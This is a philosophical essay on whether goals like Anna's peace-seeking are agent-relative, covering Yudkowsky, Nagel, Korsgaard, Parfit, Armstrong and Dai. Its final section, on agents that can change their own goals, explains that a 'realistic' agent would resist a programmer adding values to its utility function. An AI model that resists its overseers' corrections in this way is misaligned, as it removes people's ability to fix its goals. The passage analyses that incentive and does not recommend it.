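Yudkowsky's theory of the word "right" is one of the more detailed attempts to fix a standard in this way. He notes that "sexy" can stand for a function with two inputs, the admirer and the person admired, so that the answer changes with the admirer's taste. It can also stand for one particular taste, so that the only input is the person admired. He thinks "right" works in the second way, as a function that evaluates a situation by whether the child survived, whether anyone else died, whether people are happy and in control of their lives, and many other things.

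The function doesn't depend on what the speaker currently wants. So if Yudkowsky took his pill, it still wouldn't be right for him to kill people. He might kill them anyway, but he would then be acting on something other than morality.

Yudkowsky wrote *Morality as Fixed Computation* because the philosopher Toby Ord had summarised his view as saying that what I should do is what I would try to do if I were fully informed. To explain why he rejected this summary, Yudkowsky describes two calculators. When somebody presses 2, + and 3, the first calculates 2 + 3. The second calculates what it will itself display, so whatever it displays is correct. Yudkowsky thinks we are like the first calculator. A person deciding what to do asks what will keep people from getting hurt, rather than what she is going to decide.

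Yudkowsky's examples also show that a standard can be fixed and still refer to the person who has it. In *The Meaning of Right*, the questions are mostly about people in general, like Anna's. In the later post, one is about how to save "my friends, and my people", which Beatriz could also ask. A pill that made Beatriz indifferent to Colombia would not change her current standard, but that standard refers to her country.

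Ord asked where the fixed question comes from, using a hypothetical case. Mary values only her own pleasure, but certain arguments would persuade her to value everyone's pleasure equally, and no further argument would change her mind. Ord asked whether the question that defines "should" for her is about her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky answered that her starting point includes both her concern for her own pleasure and her openness to those arguments, and that "should" refers to what she would value after hearing them, which is everyone's pleasure. Mary's present goal is therefore agent-relative and the goal she would reach is agent-neutral, though both come from her own attitudes.

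Yudkowsky distinguishes between changing someone's values with arguments and changing them with drugs. If a drug changed Mary's values, he would say that it had harmed her, while a change that her existing standards approved of would be moral progress. But he admits that this distinction is itself a moral judgment. Ord pointed out that Mary's present values might approve of one change, and her new values might approve of another, even though her present values would have rejected the final result. He asked whether two good changes would then have made a bad one. Yudkowsky also conceded that people might reach different conclusions if they heard the same arguments in a different order.

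There may be no single answer to what Anna would value after ideal reflection. She might become a pacifist if she read refugees' letters before soldiers' memoirs, and a believer in just wars if she read them in the reverse order. Joe Carlsmith's worry that no way of idealizing a person's reflection is privileged applies here. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants ideal reflection to determine what is valuable. It is much weaker evidence that Anna's goal is about her, because with either view she could say what she hopes for without mentioning herself.

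### Bob, Sally and the word "wrong"

The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that Yudkowsky's theory leaves no room for moral disagreement. Yudkowsky quotes the objection in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008). In Chappell's example, Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. If Bob means only that his own moral standards prohibit it, Sally can hardly dispute that. But they plainly do disagree, so the theory must be about something other than morality.

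Yudkowsky replies that Bob can be mistaken about his own standards, because he can't directly see what they imply. He may have false beliefs about what a fetus can perceive, or be confused about consciousness. He may have been a Christian as a child, and that upbringing may still affect his verdict even though he no longer considers it a good influence. Sally can therefore tell Bob he is wrong, provided they share the standard he is wrong about. Yudkowsky thinks people usually share enough of a standard for this, since human minds are so similar. If Bob and Sally didn't, they would be mistaken in thinking they disagreed. Yudkowsky compares such a pair to a machine that maximizes paperclips and one that maximizes pencils, which do different things without disagreeing about anything.

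This reply explains most ordinary moral arguments, in which at least one person has some fact wrong or hasn't thought things through. But it doesn't answer the strongest form of the objection. Suppose Bob and Sally know every relevant fact, have heard every argument and still give opposite answers. Most people would say they now disagree more deeply than ever, while Yudkowsky has to say they have stopped disagreeing. He can hope such cases are rare among people, but that is a guess about psychology, and Chappell's objection is about what the word "wrong" means.

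Some of Yudkowsky's readers also thought he was a moral relativist without admitting it. Allan Crossman argued that if each person's standard can be judged only by some person's standard, there is no objective way to say that one is more correct. Ord agreed. Another reader, who was willing to call a paperclip maximizer an abomination, denied that the theory was relativist and suggested that a relativist would think such a judgment meaningless.

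Anna and the general can oppose each other even if they don't mean the same thing by "valuable". She wants the war to end and he wants it to continue, and they can't both succeed. Chappell's objection is a problem for theories of what moral words mean, and it would be a problem for Anna's goal only if that goal had to contain a moral word.

### Wanting to do whatever is right

Some people's goals do contain moral words. A man might support peace only because he wants to do whatever is right and believes that supporting peace is right. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith criticized people whose only basic moral motive is of this kind. He argued that good people care directly about honesty, about their friends and children, and about justice, and that someone who cares about these things only because they count as right has made a fetish of morality. Smith was developing an idea from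 Bernard Williams about a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. Williams said that the man has one thought too many if he saves his wife both because she is his wife and because morality permits it in such cases.

The complaint is especially relevant to a subjectivist. If "right" just means "what I would favour after ideal reflection", a person who wants only to do whatever is right wants to do whatever she would favour after such reflection. Her goal refers to her twice, once as the person who acts and once as the person whose attitudes set the standard. This is the critic's version of Anna's goal, and it would explain why somebody might take the pill. If the standard is fixed in the way Yudkowsky proposes, Anna has no such reason to take it, but she still cares about peace only because it meets the standard.

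One reply to Smith is that wanting to do what is right needn't be a person's only motive. Anna cares directly about people not being shelled, but she also knows she might be wrong about a particular settlement, such as one that ends the fighting by leaving a minority in bondage. Her desire to get such questions right doesn't seem fetishistic. It makes her listen to people who object to the treaty, and it may keep her working in a month when she is too tired to feel much for anyone.

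Smith's complaint still applies to someone who has no other motive. We can test whether Anna is like that by imagining that a philosopher half persuades her that peace is neither right nor wrong. If she cares about peace only because it is right, she will begin to lose interest. If she cares about the people in the shelled towns, she will probably suspect a mistake in the argument, and she will still want the shelling to stop while she looks for it.

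## Can personal goals be turned into shared ones, and what would that change?

Sceptics have tried to show that Anna's goal is really about Anna, whereas Nagel once argued that no reason is purely personal. In *The Possibility of Altruism*, he claimed that if Beatriz really has reason to want peace in Colombia, then everyone has reason to want it. He thought that anyone who denied this would have to be a kind of solipsist, someone who believes that no mind is real except her own.

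### Nagel's argument from the reality of other people

Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, introduces the argument with a familiar question. A man is tormenting a stranger, and someone asks him, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" He would dislike it, but he would also resent it, and his resentment would include the thought that his dislike gave his tormentor a reason to stop. But to a tormentor who didn't know him, he would be just some person. So he already believes that a person's suffering gives others a reason to stop causing it, and he must accept that the stranger's suffering gives him a reason to stop.

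The full argument is more technical. Nicholas Sturgeon reconstructed it in 1974 in order to attack it, and Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, goes through his version. Suppose Beatriz is in a town under bombardment and thinks she has reason to get out. The argument then runs roughly like this:

1. Beatriz is one person among others who are equally real. So whatever she can say about herself using "I", she must also be able to say impersonally, in a description of the world that leaves out which person she is.
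2. Her thought "I have reason to get out" has motivational content. If she accepts it, she will be at least somewhat inclined to leave, or to want to be elsewhere.
3. The impersonal thought that a certain woman has reason to get out describes the same situation, so it should have the same motivational content for her.
4. If the woman's reason is purely relative, the impersonal thought doesn't have that content. It says only that someone has a reason of her own to leave, which gives nobody else a motive to want her safe.
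5. So if Beatriz accepts a purely relative reason, she can't think about herself as she thinks about people in general. Nagel called this split "dissociation", and he took it as a failure to believe that other people are as real as she is.

If the argument worked, it would rule out much more than egoism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it would arguably also refute prohibitions like Emil's and special duties to one's own family. Beatriz could favour Colombia only if a reason shared by everybody supported doing so.

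Even then, the content of her goal would stay the same. Nagel's conclusion would mean only that she had no good reason for the goal unless everyone else also had reason to promote it.

### The runner on first base

Sturgeon argued that step 4 depends on two assumptions that Nagel hadn't stated. One is that a thought about reasons can move a person only if it is about her own reasons or lets her infer something about them. The other is that someone who thinks impersonally must set aside everything she knows about who she is. Together they explain why "a certain woman has reason to get out" leaves Beatriz unmoved, since she can't add "and I am that woman". But they also prevent her from inferring "I have reason to promote peace" from "everyone has reason to promote peace". No impersonal thought could then move anyone, so neutral reasons would fail Nagel's test along with relative ones.

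If Nagel drops the second assumption, step 4 is no longer true. Sturgeon's example is a baseball player who believes, in impersonal terms, that the runner on first base has reason to try to steal second. If he also knows that he is the runner, this belief can move him to run, even if he thinks the reason is his alone.

This seems right, and Perry's trail of sugar supports it. Perry had to think "I am making a mess" before he stopped, but nobody would infer that he doubted the other shoppers existed. In the baseball game, the fielder at second base has reason to tag the runner out. Each player knows that the other is real and has a reason opposed to his own. A person can therefore fully believe that other people are real and still think that some of their reasons aren't reasons for him.

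Nagel abandoned the argument because of Sturgeon's objections and gave up its conclusion in stages. In a postscript he later added to the book, he said the argument showed only that every relative reason has a corresponding neutral one, and that the relative reason might keep some force of its own. On this view, Beatriz's reason to want peace in Colombia gives everyone else a reason to want it, but she may have an additional reason that they lack.

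In *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel decided that some relative reasons have no neutral counterpart. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro may have a good reason to do it, but strangers have no reason to help him. Nagel thought that people have the authority to make their own pain, freedom and basic needs matter to everyone, but not to make things outside themselves matter to everyone. Korsgaard illustrates this with someone who wants a statue of herself on campus after her death. It would be odd if her wanting it gave everyone a reason to put it there. Korsgaard suspects that Nagel changed his mind because of Williams, who had argued that a purely impartial morality leaves people too little room to live their own lives.

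### An observer who is nobody in particular

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Nagel's original argument ingenious and suggests that he may have given it up too soon. Thomas, writing in an undergraduate journal at Boston College, tries to repair it. He imagines an observer who is no one in particular, knows every fact about everyone's experience, and controls what everyone does. The observer knows what it is like to be A, including A's feeling of being A rather than B, and knows the same about B. It has no reason to make A put A's happiness first.

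Now suppose that you jump from the observer's position into a random mind and find that you are A. Thomas argues that you have learned nothing, even though it may seem important that A's happiness will be yours, because the observer already knew about A's feeling of being A. The fact that A's happiness is yours therefore can't be a new reason to promote it. It could be a new reason only if B's experiences were less real than A's, which would be solipsism.

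Thomas thinks this answers Sturgeon, because the runner can now remember that he is the runner, as long as he sees that this gives him no reason to favour himself over the other players.

Lewis's two gods raise a difficulty for this argument. Each knows every true proposition about his world, but would still learn something if he found out which mountain he was on. Thomas could reply that this isn't a further fact about the world, and Lewis would agree. But an egoist can agree too and still say that it matters to him which person he is. Thomas needs the premise that only facts the observer could know can give people reasons, and the egoist denies this. Thomas does allow self-knowledge one role, since people learn from it which actions they can perform.

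The argument also proves less than Nagel wanted. Thomas distinguishes between having a reason to promote everyone's interests equally and having no reason to favour anyone, and attributes only the second to the observer. But an observer with no reason to favour anyone might have no reason to help anyone either. The thought experiment yields neutral reasons only if we add that people's interests are worth promoting whoever they belong to, and Thomas admits that nothing in the experiment requires this assumption.

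### Reasons that arise between people

Korsgaard agrees with the young Nagel that reasons are meant to be shared, but she thinks he misunderstood what sharing them involves. On one view, neutral values exist independently of anyone's interests and give everybody reasons. On the view she prefers, intersubjectivism, people start with their own interests, which become reasons for others as people come to share one another's ends. These reasons would not exist in a world without people to share them.

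The two views differ on whether value can be added across persons. If happiness is valuable in itself, two happy people are better than one. But if my happiness is good because it is good for me, and yours because it is good for you, the sum of the two isn't good *for* anyone. Korsgaard therefore denies that values can be added in this way. That is awkward for Anna, who supports a treaty that would end four wars and prolong one, because she would need some justification other than that it ends more wars than it prolongs.

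Korsgaard also divides ambitions like Clara's into two parts. In Korsgaard's example, a scholar wants to write a book on Kant's ethics so good that every ethics class will require it. The scholar thinks that *someone* should write such a book, and she wants to be that someone. This wish may motivate her through years of hard work. But if it were also a reason, she would have reason to stop a rival from finishing a similar book, which Korsgaard calls a perversion of ambition. Love has the same two parts. A lover thinks that someone should make his darling happy and very much wants to be that someone, but something has gone wrong with his love if he drives away other people who make her happy.

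By this standard, Clara goes wrong when she takes the job from a mediator with a better chance of ending the war, because she treats a motive as if it were a reason. This is a criticism of her goal, not a redescription of it. Korsgaard says that the personal element in an ambition can't be eliminated, so the x in Clara's brackets would remain.

Korsgaard's treatment of prohibitions applies to Emil. Nagel imagined someone who needs an old woman's help to save a life and can get it only by twisting her grandchild's arm until the child screams. He thought the reason not to twist the arm was relative to the person doing the twisting. Korsgaard objects that the child would then have no grounds for complaint. If a climber has a relative reason to climb Kilimanjaro and stays at home, other people may think him irrational, but it is none of their business. The twisted arm, however, is the child's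 business. She concludes that the reason belongs to both the child and the person twisting the arm, and that it comes from the demand people make on one another not to be used as mere tools.

She follows Kant in holding that we use a person as a mere tool if we treat him in a way to which he couldn't possibly consent. So in Williams's case, it matters what the captives want. Shooting is easier to justify if one of them steps forward and asks Jim to shoot him, and refusing is easier to justify if they are pacifists who would rather die than ask an innocent man to kill. Jim can save nineteen lives by taking one in both cases, so counting lives alone can't explain the difference.

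The argument about complaints has a gap, though, because a reason can refer to the person who has it and still give someone else grounds to complain. Suppose Clara has promised Dirk that she will deliver some medicine. Her reason to deliver it is agent-relative, since it depends on the promise being hers, but Dirk can complain if she doesn't.

### Three things "shared" can mean

Korsgaard sometimes describes neutral reasons as common property and relative reasons as personal property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this reflects a more general confusion between a reason's form and whether it is "essentially shared". A reason is essentially shared if, whenever one person has it, everyone else has an equal reason to help him act on it.

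A reason can be neutral in form without being shared in this way. For example, it is a neutral principle that everyone has a reason not to commit violent assault, but it doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to prevent other people's assaults. Nagel missed this because he assumed from the start that every reason is a reason to promote something. The encyclopedia credits Korsgaard with seeing this mistake more clearly than his other critics, which makes it more surprising that she conflates the two distinctions herself.

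"Shared" can also mean that other people can understand a reason and feel its force, but this doesn't guarantee that they have a goal in common. Korsgaard relies on this sense when she discusses the mountaineer, who can talk about the views, the struggle with the weather and the fears she has overcome, so that even people who hate heights can see the point of climbing. Similarly, Beatriz can tell her Sudanese colleague why Colombia matters to her, and he may understand perfectly because he feels the same way about Sudan, but their aims will still differ.

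In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard herself conceded that consistency isn't enough to bridge this gap. I may have to admit, to be consistent, that your desires are reasons for you as mine are for me, but we each still have our own reasons, and those reasons may still conflict. She thought reasons had to be public from the beginning. This claim is more ambitious than the one about complaints, and a defender of relative reasons can reasonably ask why he should accept it.

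### Is being me a reason to care?

One can also doubt agent-relative reasons by starting with the one that seems most secure, each person's reason to care about herself. In *Selfish Reasons*, Setiya (2015) denies that anyone has a reason to care about her own well-being just because it is hers. He sets aside reasons to care about it as a means to something else. If Anna looks after her heart only so that she can finish the disarmament treaty, her concern for her health isn't self-concern in his sense.

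Guillot and O'Brien (2023), in *Self Matters*, test the idea with a drug trial. One of ten participants received a new diabetes drug and the other nine a placebo. The scientists then discover that the drug will very probably paralyse whoever took it. A participant who hears this feels sorry for the unlucky person. If she then learns that *she* took the drug, she feels something quite different. (Guillot and O'Brien chose paralysis instead of pain because a person's own pain may move her without any thought of "me".)

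Setiya recognises this dread but asks what could justify it. Guillot and O'Brien reconstruct his argument as follows. To think of someone as "me" is to know her in an especially direct way. I know what she believes and where her limbs are without inferring it. If her being me gave me a special reason to care about her, that reason would have to come from this way of knowing her. But knowing someone in an unusual way is no reason to care more about her, so her being me gives me no special reason to care.

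He thinks people may still look after themselves, because anyone's humanity is enough to justify loving them. I am as human as anyone else, so I may love myself and care disproportionately about my own interests. A personal goal can then have an impersonal justification. Anna may want [x is safe], with an x that nobody can remove, while her reason for wanting it would equally justify loving Dirk.

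Guillot and O'Brien answer that Setiya leaves out action. A person also *acts* as herself, and when she acts, the only thing she changes directly is herself. Setiya had considered this and replied that it would only make her valuable to herself as a tool. They think this misdescribes ordinary action. Someone with a paralysed hand might type by using her good hand to push its fingers onto the keys, and she would then be using the paralysed hand as a tool, but people don't normally type that way. A person deciding whether to write a letter doesn't first choose herself as the best available instrument for writing it.

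On this account, a person sets her own goals and judges what is useful for reaching them. If she values anything, she must also place some value on herself as the judge of its value, just as an Olympic champion who treasures her medal can't sensibly think the judges were incompetent. This gives her a reason to care about herself that doesn't depend on her usefulness for anything else.

I find this more convincing for deliberation than for dread. Anna can't decide anything without relying on her own judgment, but it isn't obvious why that should make her dread being paralysed next year, apart from what paralysis would stop her doing. Guillot and O'Brien suggest that someone who can foresee that a future event will one day be happening *now* already has reason to give it special weight. A critic could reply that events in other people's futures will also one day be happening now, to them.

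The self-concern that Guillot and O'Brien defend is modest. Following the philosopher Richard Wollheim, they say that a person's future matters to her in a way that other people's futures don't, though not necessarily more. Wollheim compares this to a woman insuring her own house and not her neighbour's, which doesn't show that she would rather his burned down. Self-concern doesn't have to aim at comfort either. A resistance fighter may care about her future as her own and want above all to do the right thing in it, even if it kills her. Anna could have this kind of self-concern and still put peace first.

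### Two kings who want the same thing

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant argues that the desire for happiness can't provide a law for everyone, even though everyone has it, because each person wants his own happiness and these desires often conflict. He illustrates this with a joke about Francis I of France, who supposedly pledged to the Emperor Charles V that he wanted what Charles wanted, when each of them wanted Milan for himself.

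Each king's goal can be written as [x has Milan], where x is the king who holds the goal. If Francis had wanted the same outcome as Charles, he would have wanted [Charles has Milan], and they would have had nothing to fight about.

People who say they want peace may be in the same position as the kings. Suppose two presidents are at war over a province, and each wants peace with the province in his own hands. Both can truthfully tell a mediator that they want the war to end. Whether she can help them depends on how each compares peace without the province to continued war. If each values peace with the province at 10, peace without it at 4 and continued war at 0, both prefer any settlement to none, and she may be able to broker one. If each instead values peace without the province at −5, neither will accept a treaty that gives it to the other. The presidents' aims are agent-relative in both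 cases, but they are as badly placed as the kings only in the second.

If Nagel's original argument had succeeded, it would help somewhat with the dispute between the two presidents over the province. Each would have a reason to promote the other's getting the province as well as his own getting it. Only one of them could get it, but both would be weighing the same considerations, and an outsider could check whether they had weighed them correctly. On Korsgaard's approach, they would look for reasons that each could offer the other. "It's ours" wouldn't work, because both can say it. The wishes of the people who live in the province might be a better reason.

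### The parents' dilemma

Relative aims can do damage even among people who wish each other well. *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* (Hammerton 2020) discusses a case of Parfit's in which two parents can each save either their own child from a lesser harm or the other's child from a greater one. To illustrate, suppose that saving one's own child benefits that child by 4, saving the other's child benefits that child by 10, and a child whom both parents save gets both benefits.

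| | Second parent saves own child | Second parent saves first parent's child |
|---|---|---|
| **First parent saves own child** | Each child gets 4 | First parent's child gets 14, the other 0 |
| **First parent saves second parent's child** | First parent's child gets 0, the other 14 | Each child gets 10 |

If the first parent saves her own child, that child gets 4 more, whatever the second parent does, and the same holds for the second parent. So if each does what is best for their own child, both children get 4, although both could have had 10. Parents who wanted the most benefit for the two children together would avoid this problem, since each would give the other's child 10 rather than give their own child 4.

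Parfit calls a moral theory *directly collectively self-defeating* if, when everyone successfully follows it, they achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had. In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979), he argues that agent-neutral theories by definition cannot be self-defeating in this way, but that agent-relative theories can be, including ordinary morality, which tells parents to look after their own children first.

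Parfit concluded that ordinary morality needs revising, and he proposed two revisions. The first says that when following a rule would be self-defeating, everyone should ideally do what would better achieve the aims of each. The second covers cases where not everyone will do so. It says that each person should do their part if enough others will, where "enough" means that those who cooperate achieve their own aims better than if nobody cooperated. If there are two parents, each should save the other's child if the other parent will do the same. The parents still care specially about their own children, and they act together to achieve these relative aims.

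The problem also affects prohibitions. Hammerton takes an example from Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau, in which Charlie and Debbie each have a desire to kill that will lead them to kill three children each. Each also has one dose of a drug, which prevents one killing if its owner takes it and two if the other person takes it. If Charlie and Debbie each try to minimize their *own* killings, both will take their own dose and kill two children each. If they swapped doses, each would kill one. Two people with Emil's horror of killing could therefore kill more children if each tries to minimize their own killings than if they cooperate.

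Forcehimes and Semrau think this discredits the evaluator-relative rankings that some consequentialists use to defend prohibitions. Hammerton replies that the difficulty is much like Parfit's and has a similar solution. Consequentialists can't add Parfit's revisions as extra rules, because their only rule is to bring about the best outcome. But they can rank outcomes so that, relative to each person, the one in which everyone cooperates is better than any in which they don't.

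This works, but the agent's ranking then no longer measures only how well her original goal is met. In the parents' dilemma, the first parent would have to rank the outcome where her child gets 10 above the one where her child gets 14, though she may be right to. Hammerton gives three answers to the complaint that such additions are ad hoc. First, ordinary morality is already complicated, so a small addition to meet a serious objection is legitimate. Second, Parfit had a deeper justification for his revisions, that moral theories go wrong when they consider only the effects of single acts and ignore what people do together. Third, several critics argued that ordinary morality already contains rules that keep it from defeating itself, and Parfit made a significant concession on this point in 1986. The last answer seems to me the most persuasive, because real parents make promises to each other,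 and most of them think they should keep these promises even when breaking one would help their child.

Philosophers also disagree about whether self-defeat is a fault in a moral theory. Parfit held that no plausible moral theory can be directly collectively self-defeating. Mark Budolfson disagrees in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*. The matter is simpler for goals, because the two parents can see that something has gone wrong without a theory. Each prefers 10 to 4 by her own standard, so each has reason to want an arrangement that binds them both. Governments that care only about their own security can have the same reason to sign a disarmament treaty.

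### When people with the same aim fail anyway

A common aim doesn't guarantee success. Suppose Anna and Dirk both want the war to end, and each has to back one of two peace plans without knowing what the other will do. If both back the Geneva plan, the chance of peace is 90 per cent. If both back the Nairobi plan, it is 60 per cent. If they split, both plans fail. Anna has heard a rumour that Dirk favours Nairobi, and Dirk has heard the same about Anna. So they both back Nairobi, and each does the best they can given what the other does.

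Parfit's notion of self-defeat compares everyone following a theory with nobody following it, so this case doesn't qualify. If Anna and Dirk had both backed Geneva, each would also have done the best thing given the other's choice. So people can successfully follow an agent-neutral theory and still end up with the worse of two outcomes. Sachs (2004) goes further and argues that self-defeat is nearly universal among moral theories, and that consequentialist theories with common aims have the most to lose from the charge. This seems plausible, because a theory that judges acts only by their results has little else to appeal to when the results are bad.

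But Anna and Dirk's problem is much easier to solve than the parents'. If Anna and Dirk agree by phone on Geneva, neither has any reason to break the agreement, because switching to Nairobi alone would wreck both plans. The two parents can also agree by phone to save each other's children, but each still knows that her own child would get 14 instead of 10 if she broke the agreement and the other parent kept it.

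## How should an agent represent what it values?

A goal that contains a pronoun like "my" is definite only once we know who holds it. Suppose Beatriz, who is Colombian, falls ill and leaves Dirk, who is Dutch, a note: "Do whatever brings peace to my country." If Dirk copied the sentence into his own diary and acted on it, he would work for peace in the Netherlands. To carry on her work, he has to replace "my country" with "Colombia" or "Beatriz's country". Beatriz never needed to make this change, because "my" in her own thoughts could only mean hers.

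People rarely have to think about this, because each person has one body and one past. Researchers who study artificial agents have had to be more careful, because engineers can copy a program along with its goal.

### Two nationalists and a duplicated woman

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) considers two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". They want different things, which would be obvious if each replaced "my country" with its name. Armstrong concludes that identical agents can have different preferences if those preferences contain pronouns.

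Armstrong needs this point for a puzzle about duplicated people. In one version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, an experimenter tosses a fair coin and creates one woman if it lands heads, or two identical women in separate, identical rooms if it lands tails. Philosophers usually ask how probable such a woman should think heads is, but Armstrong asks what she should do, and argues that the answer depends on how the copies feel about each other.

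To illustrate, suppose the experimenter offers every woman he has created a ticket that costs *p* and pays 1 if the coin landed tails. Being exact copies, they will all decide alike. If they care only about some cause, such as making paperclips, and would spend any winnings on it, then after tails the cause gains from two tickets. The expected gain is

½ × (−*p*) + ½ × 2(1 − *p*) = 1 − 3*p*/2

so they should buy at any price below two thirds. If they care instead about the average well-being of everyone who exists, and nobody else does, the second ticket doesn't raise the average. The expected gain is then ½ − *p*, and they should buy only below one half.

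Copies with either of these goals agree about which outcomes are better, because neither goal refers to a particular copy. Selfish copies disagree, even though Armstrong gives them all the motto "everything to me!", because after tails each would rather have any gain for herself than let the other have it. He adds that selfishness isn't clearly defined here, since its psychological and physical versions lead to different decisions.

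Two copies of Anna would work together, and one would step aside if the other was the better mediator. Two copies of Clara would be rivals as soon as they woke up. Beatriz's goal also contains a pronoun, but two copies of her would get along because both would come from Colombia. Copying someone reveals a pronoun in her goal only if the pronoun refers to something different for each copy.

### One program, two utility functions

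Two machines can run the same source code and still have different goals. Suppose engineers install the same program in two warehouse robots, with the instruction to get as many crates as possible under "my" control. A utility function, in the strict sense, assigns a number to each complete state of the world. This program can't do that until we specify which robot "my" refers to. The engineers wrote a function of a world and a robot, like the function U(w, c) for centred worlds, and it becomes an ordinary utility function once we choose a robot for c.

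| State of the warehouse | Utility for the first robot | Utility for the second robot |
|---|---|---|
| First robot has 7 crates, second has 3 | 7 | 3 |
| First robot has 4 crates, second has 9 | 4 | 9 |

The robots will work against each other even though their code is identical. If they had been instructed to get as many crates as possible into the warehouse, both would have preferred the second state, with 13 crates, to the first, with 10.

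The robot doesn't need a description of itself to use the word "my". A commenter on Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* compares such a word to a file offset, a number that gives the location of data on a computer's disk. The number picks out different data if we move it to another computer, but the same data if we move the whole computer. Similarly, "my crates" refers to whatever crates the machine running the program has, wherever that machine goes.

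### Three ways to build a selfish agent

Dai, who writes about decision theory, wanted to explain how people can care more about themselves than about others, given that nobody is born with a description of himself in his brain. He described three ways to design a selfish agent:

1. It assigns value to its own perceptions. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes, works this way.
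2. It assigns value to states of the world, using a fixed function that has contained a detailed description of the agent since its creation.
3. It assigns value to states of the world, but its values change. It begins by caring about everyone, and with each new observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

The first design is like wanting to see ducks, and the other two are like wanting there to be ducks. One commenter cares how many ducks live in a pond near his childhood home. If he only wanted to believe there were many, he would take a drug that made him believe it, but he wants the ducks to be there.

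Dai argues that only the second kind of agent would choose to stay as it is. Suppose engineers are about to copy an agent of the first kind. Afterwards, one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent would prefer that the copy choose the 2 units, since both copies are its future selves. But the copy that chooses will feel only its own pleasure, so it will take the 1 unit. The original agent therefore has reason to turn itself into a different kind of agent before it is copied.

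An agent of the third kind seems to have the same problem. Once the copy that chooses sees which room it is in, it stops caring about the copy in the other room. An agent of the second kind avoids the problem if its built-in description covers both copies, because it then prefers the 2 units both before and after the copying.

Dai's original test was a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A being that reliably predicts people's choices tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the being asks the agent for, say, $100. If it lands heads, the being pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, being disposed to pay has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying just costs the agent $100. Dai says that agents of the first and third kinds refuse to pay, so before the toss they would want to change themselves.

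Dai pairs the second design with updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. A commenter suspected that by "selfish" Dai meant "not updateless". Dai denied this, but the suspicion has some basis, because whether an agent pays depends at least as much on its decision theory as on its goal. The copying example is therefore better evidence about goals.

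Dai thinks people belong to the first or third kind, or once did and have since turned themselves into the second. An artificial agent of the third kind would freeze its values to stop them from narrowing further. A person might decide that letting observations change her values had been a mistake, and try to restore her earlier values. If she restored the values she had before her first observation, she wouldn't be selfish at all. Dai doesn't say whether people should freeze their values, restore earlier ones or do neither.

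Rewinding leads to Nagel's conclusion that everyone's interests matter equally only because Dai assumes that the third kind of agent starts out caring about everyone. If an agent started out caring about nobody, rewinding would return it to indifference.

Some readers thought there was nothing to explain. One said that people are connected only to their own nervous systems and feel only their own pleasures and pains, so they naturally care about those most. Dai replied that this was the same as his first design and had all the same problems. Another reader suggested that infants first form a concept of a person that they can apply to themselves or to others, and then learn to care about each person according to how strongly they catch other people's emotions. This may well be how selfishness develops, but it doesn't settle what an adult should want for a copy of herself.

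The file-offset comparison is a more serious objection. If people can refer to themselves without a detailed description, the second design might still apply to them even though nobody is born with one. A past state of a person's brain could define who she is, and she can learn about that state through memory. Copying would still cause trouble, because a pointer to "the person with this brain" refers to someone different in each room, while a pointer to a past brain state fits both copies equally well.

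Commenters also questioned whether AIXI would refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging. AIXI is not computable, but it assumes that the world is, so none of its hypotheses can include AIXI itself. Dai offered a simplified version with two hypotheses, heads and tails. Once this simplified agent learns that the coin landed tails, it gives heads no weight and keeps its money.

Another commenter asked whether people's values are really selfish, or whether people just act on a false assumption that other people's experiences are less real than their own. This restates Nagel's charge of solipsism as a psychological hypothesis. The commenter thought neuroscience might produce evidence for either answer, but that deciding which results supported which answer would involve a moral judgment.

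### When an agent can change its own goal

Anna's pill, which would make her content with war, raises a problem that designers of artificial agents also face. An agent that can rewrite its goal must compare futures in which its goals differ. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) define three ways to do this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They call these value functions because each turns a utility function into a value for a whole course of action.

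Let u_t be the agent's utility function at time t, when it makes its choice, and let h_k be its history of actions and observations up to a later step k. A discount factor γ gives future steps less weight.

- A *hedonistic* value function evaluates each step by the utility function the agent will have after that step. It adds up the expected values of γ^(k−t) × u_(k+1)(h_k).
- An *ignorant* value function evaluates every step by the present utility function, and so adds up γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k). But it predicts the agent's future behaviour as if changing its goal would not affect how it acts.
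- A *realistic* value function also uses u_t for every step, but it predicts that the agent will act on whatever goal it then has.

We can apply all three to Anna's pill, with the same chances of peace as before.

| Value function | Refuse the pill | Take the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10% | nearly 100% |
| Ignorant | 10% | 10% |
| Realistic | 10% | 5% |

A hedonistic agent takes the pill. If it could choose any goal, it would choose one that gives every outcome the highest possible value, which would leave it with nothing to do. An ignorant agent is indifferent to the pill because it expects to keep working for peace even after the pill has removed its reason to, so it might take the pill for a trivial reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with the best available policy won't make any change to itself that it expects to do worse by its current utility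 function. It can still make harmless or useful changes.

The proof assumes that the agent plans perfectly and can foresee the effects of changing itself. A realistic agent also has reason to stop other people from changing its goal. If a programmer left something she cares about out of the agent's utility function, such as the freedom of minorities under a peace settlement, the agent would have reason to resist when she tried to add it.

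A realistic value function does not make a goal impersonal either. A realistic Clara would refuse a pill that made her content for others to make peace. The definition also assumes that u_t is already an ordinary utility function, in which what every pronoun refers to is fixed. Before Dai's copying experiment, an agent might preserve either its instruction to maximize "my pleasure" or its present ranking, on which both copies count. The copy that chooses will take 1 unit of pleasure for itself if the agent preserves the instruction, but will give 2 units to the other copy if the agent preserves the ranking. "Keep your present goal" is therefore ambiguous for any agent whose goal contains "my".

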